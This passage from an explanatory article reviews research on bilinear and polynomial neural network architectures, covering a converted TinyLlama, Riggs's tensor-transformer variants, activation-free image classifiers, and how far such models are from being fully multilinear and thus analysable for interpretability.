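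Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Its activation function contains a constant β, and setting β to 0 makes the layer bilinear. They lowered β gradually over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained the model for another 280 million. Its loss ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text with β unchanged, which means it typically assigned the right next token a probability about 5 per cent lower. The difference was still shrinking when training ended. This result suggests that researchers may not always have to train bilinear models from scratch, but the attention layers in all these models still used the ordinary softmax.

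For *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs trained four language models with about 500 million parameters on web text until they reached the same loss. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally. Also replacing softmax attention with bilinear attention required about 4 per cent more data, even though it added about 10 per cent more parameters. Allowing for this and other uncertainties, Riggs estimates that the bilinear version is between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better than softmax attention.

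In smaller models, about the size of GPT-2 Small, the bilinear versions did much worse. Riggs suspects this was because the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention at that size, so the improvement in the larger models isn't evidence that bilinear attention gets better with scale. Bilinear attention can represent fewer attention patterns than softmax attention, but its compute can grow in proportion to the length of the text, while softmax attention's compute grows with the square of the length.

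More recent evidence comes from *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026), which replaced the activation functions in image classifiers with products and the exponential in softmax with a fourth power. On ImageNet, the resulting model with 26 million parameters got 84.3 per cent right, compared with 83.6 per cent for CAFormer, an ordinary model of the same size and similar design. With about 40 million parameters, the scores were 84.9 and 84.5 per cent. The polynomial versions needed somewhat more compute per image. Products of large numbers also made training unstable, so Wang and colleagues had to introduce extra connections between layers and limit how much each layer could add.

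None of these results shows that a fully multilinear model can match an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues keep layer normalisation and divide the attention weights by their sum, so their models are not pure polynomials. Riggs's models normalise their queries and keys, which he says makes a small part of each model incompatible with the tensor method. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues built a transformer for tensor similarity that is closer to purely multilinear, but they do not compare its loss with that of a softmax model of the same size.

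Research on such models is also at an early stage. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, lists only three substantive works that use tensors to interpret language models, including one by Pearce and colleagues. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that multilinear models would be worth studying even if they never matched the best architectures, because they are complex enough to learn real tasks and simple enough to analyse exactly.
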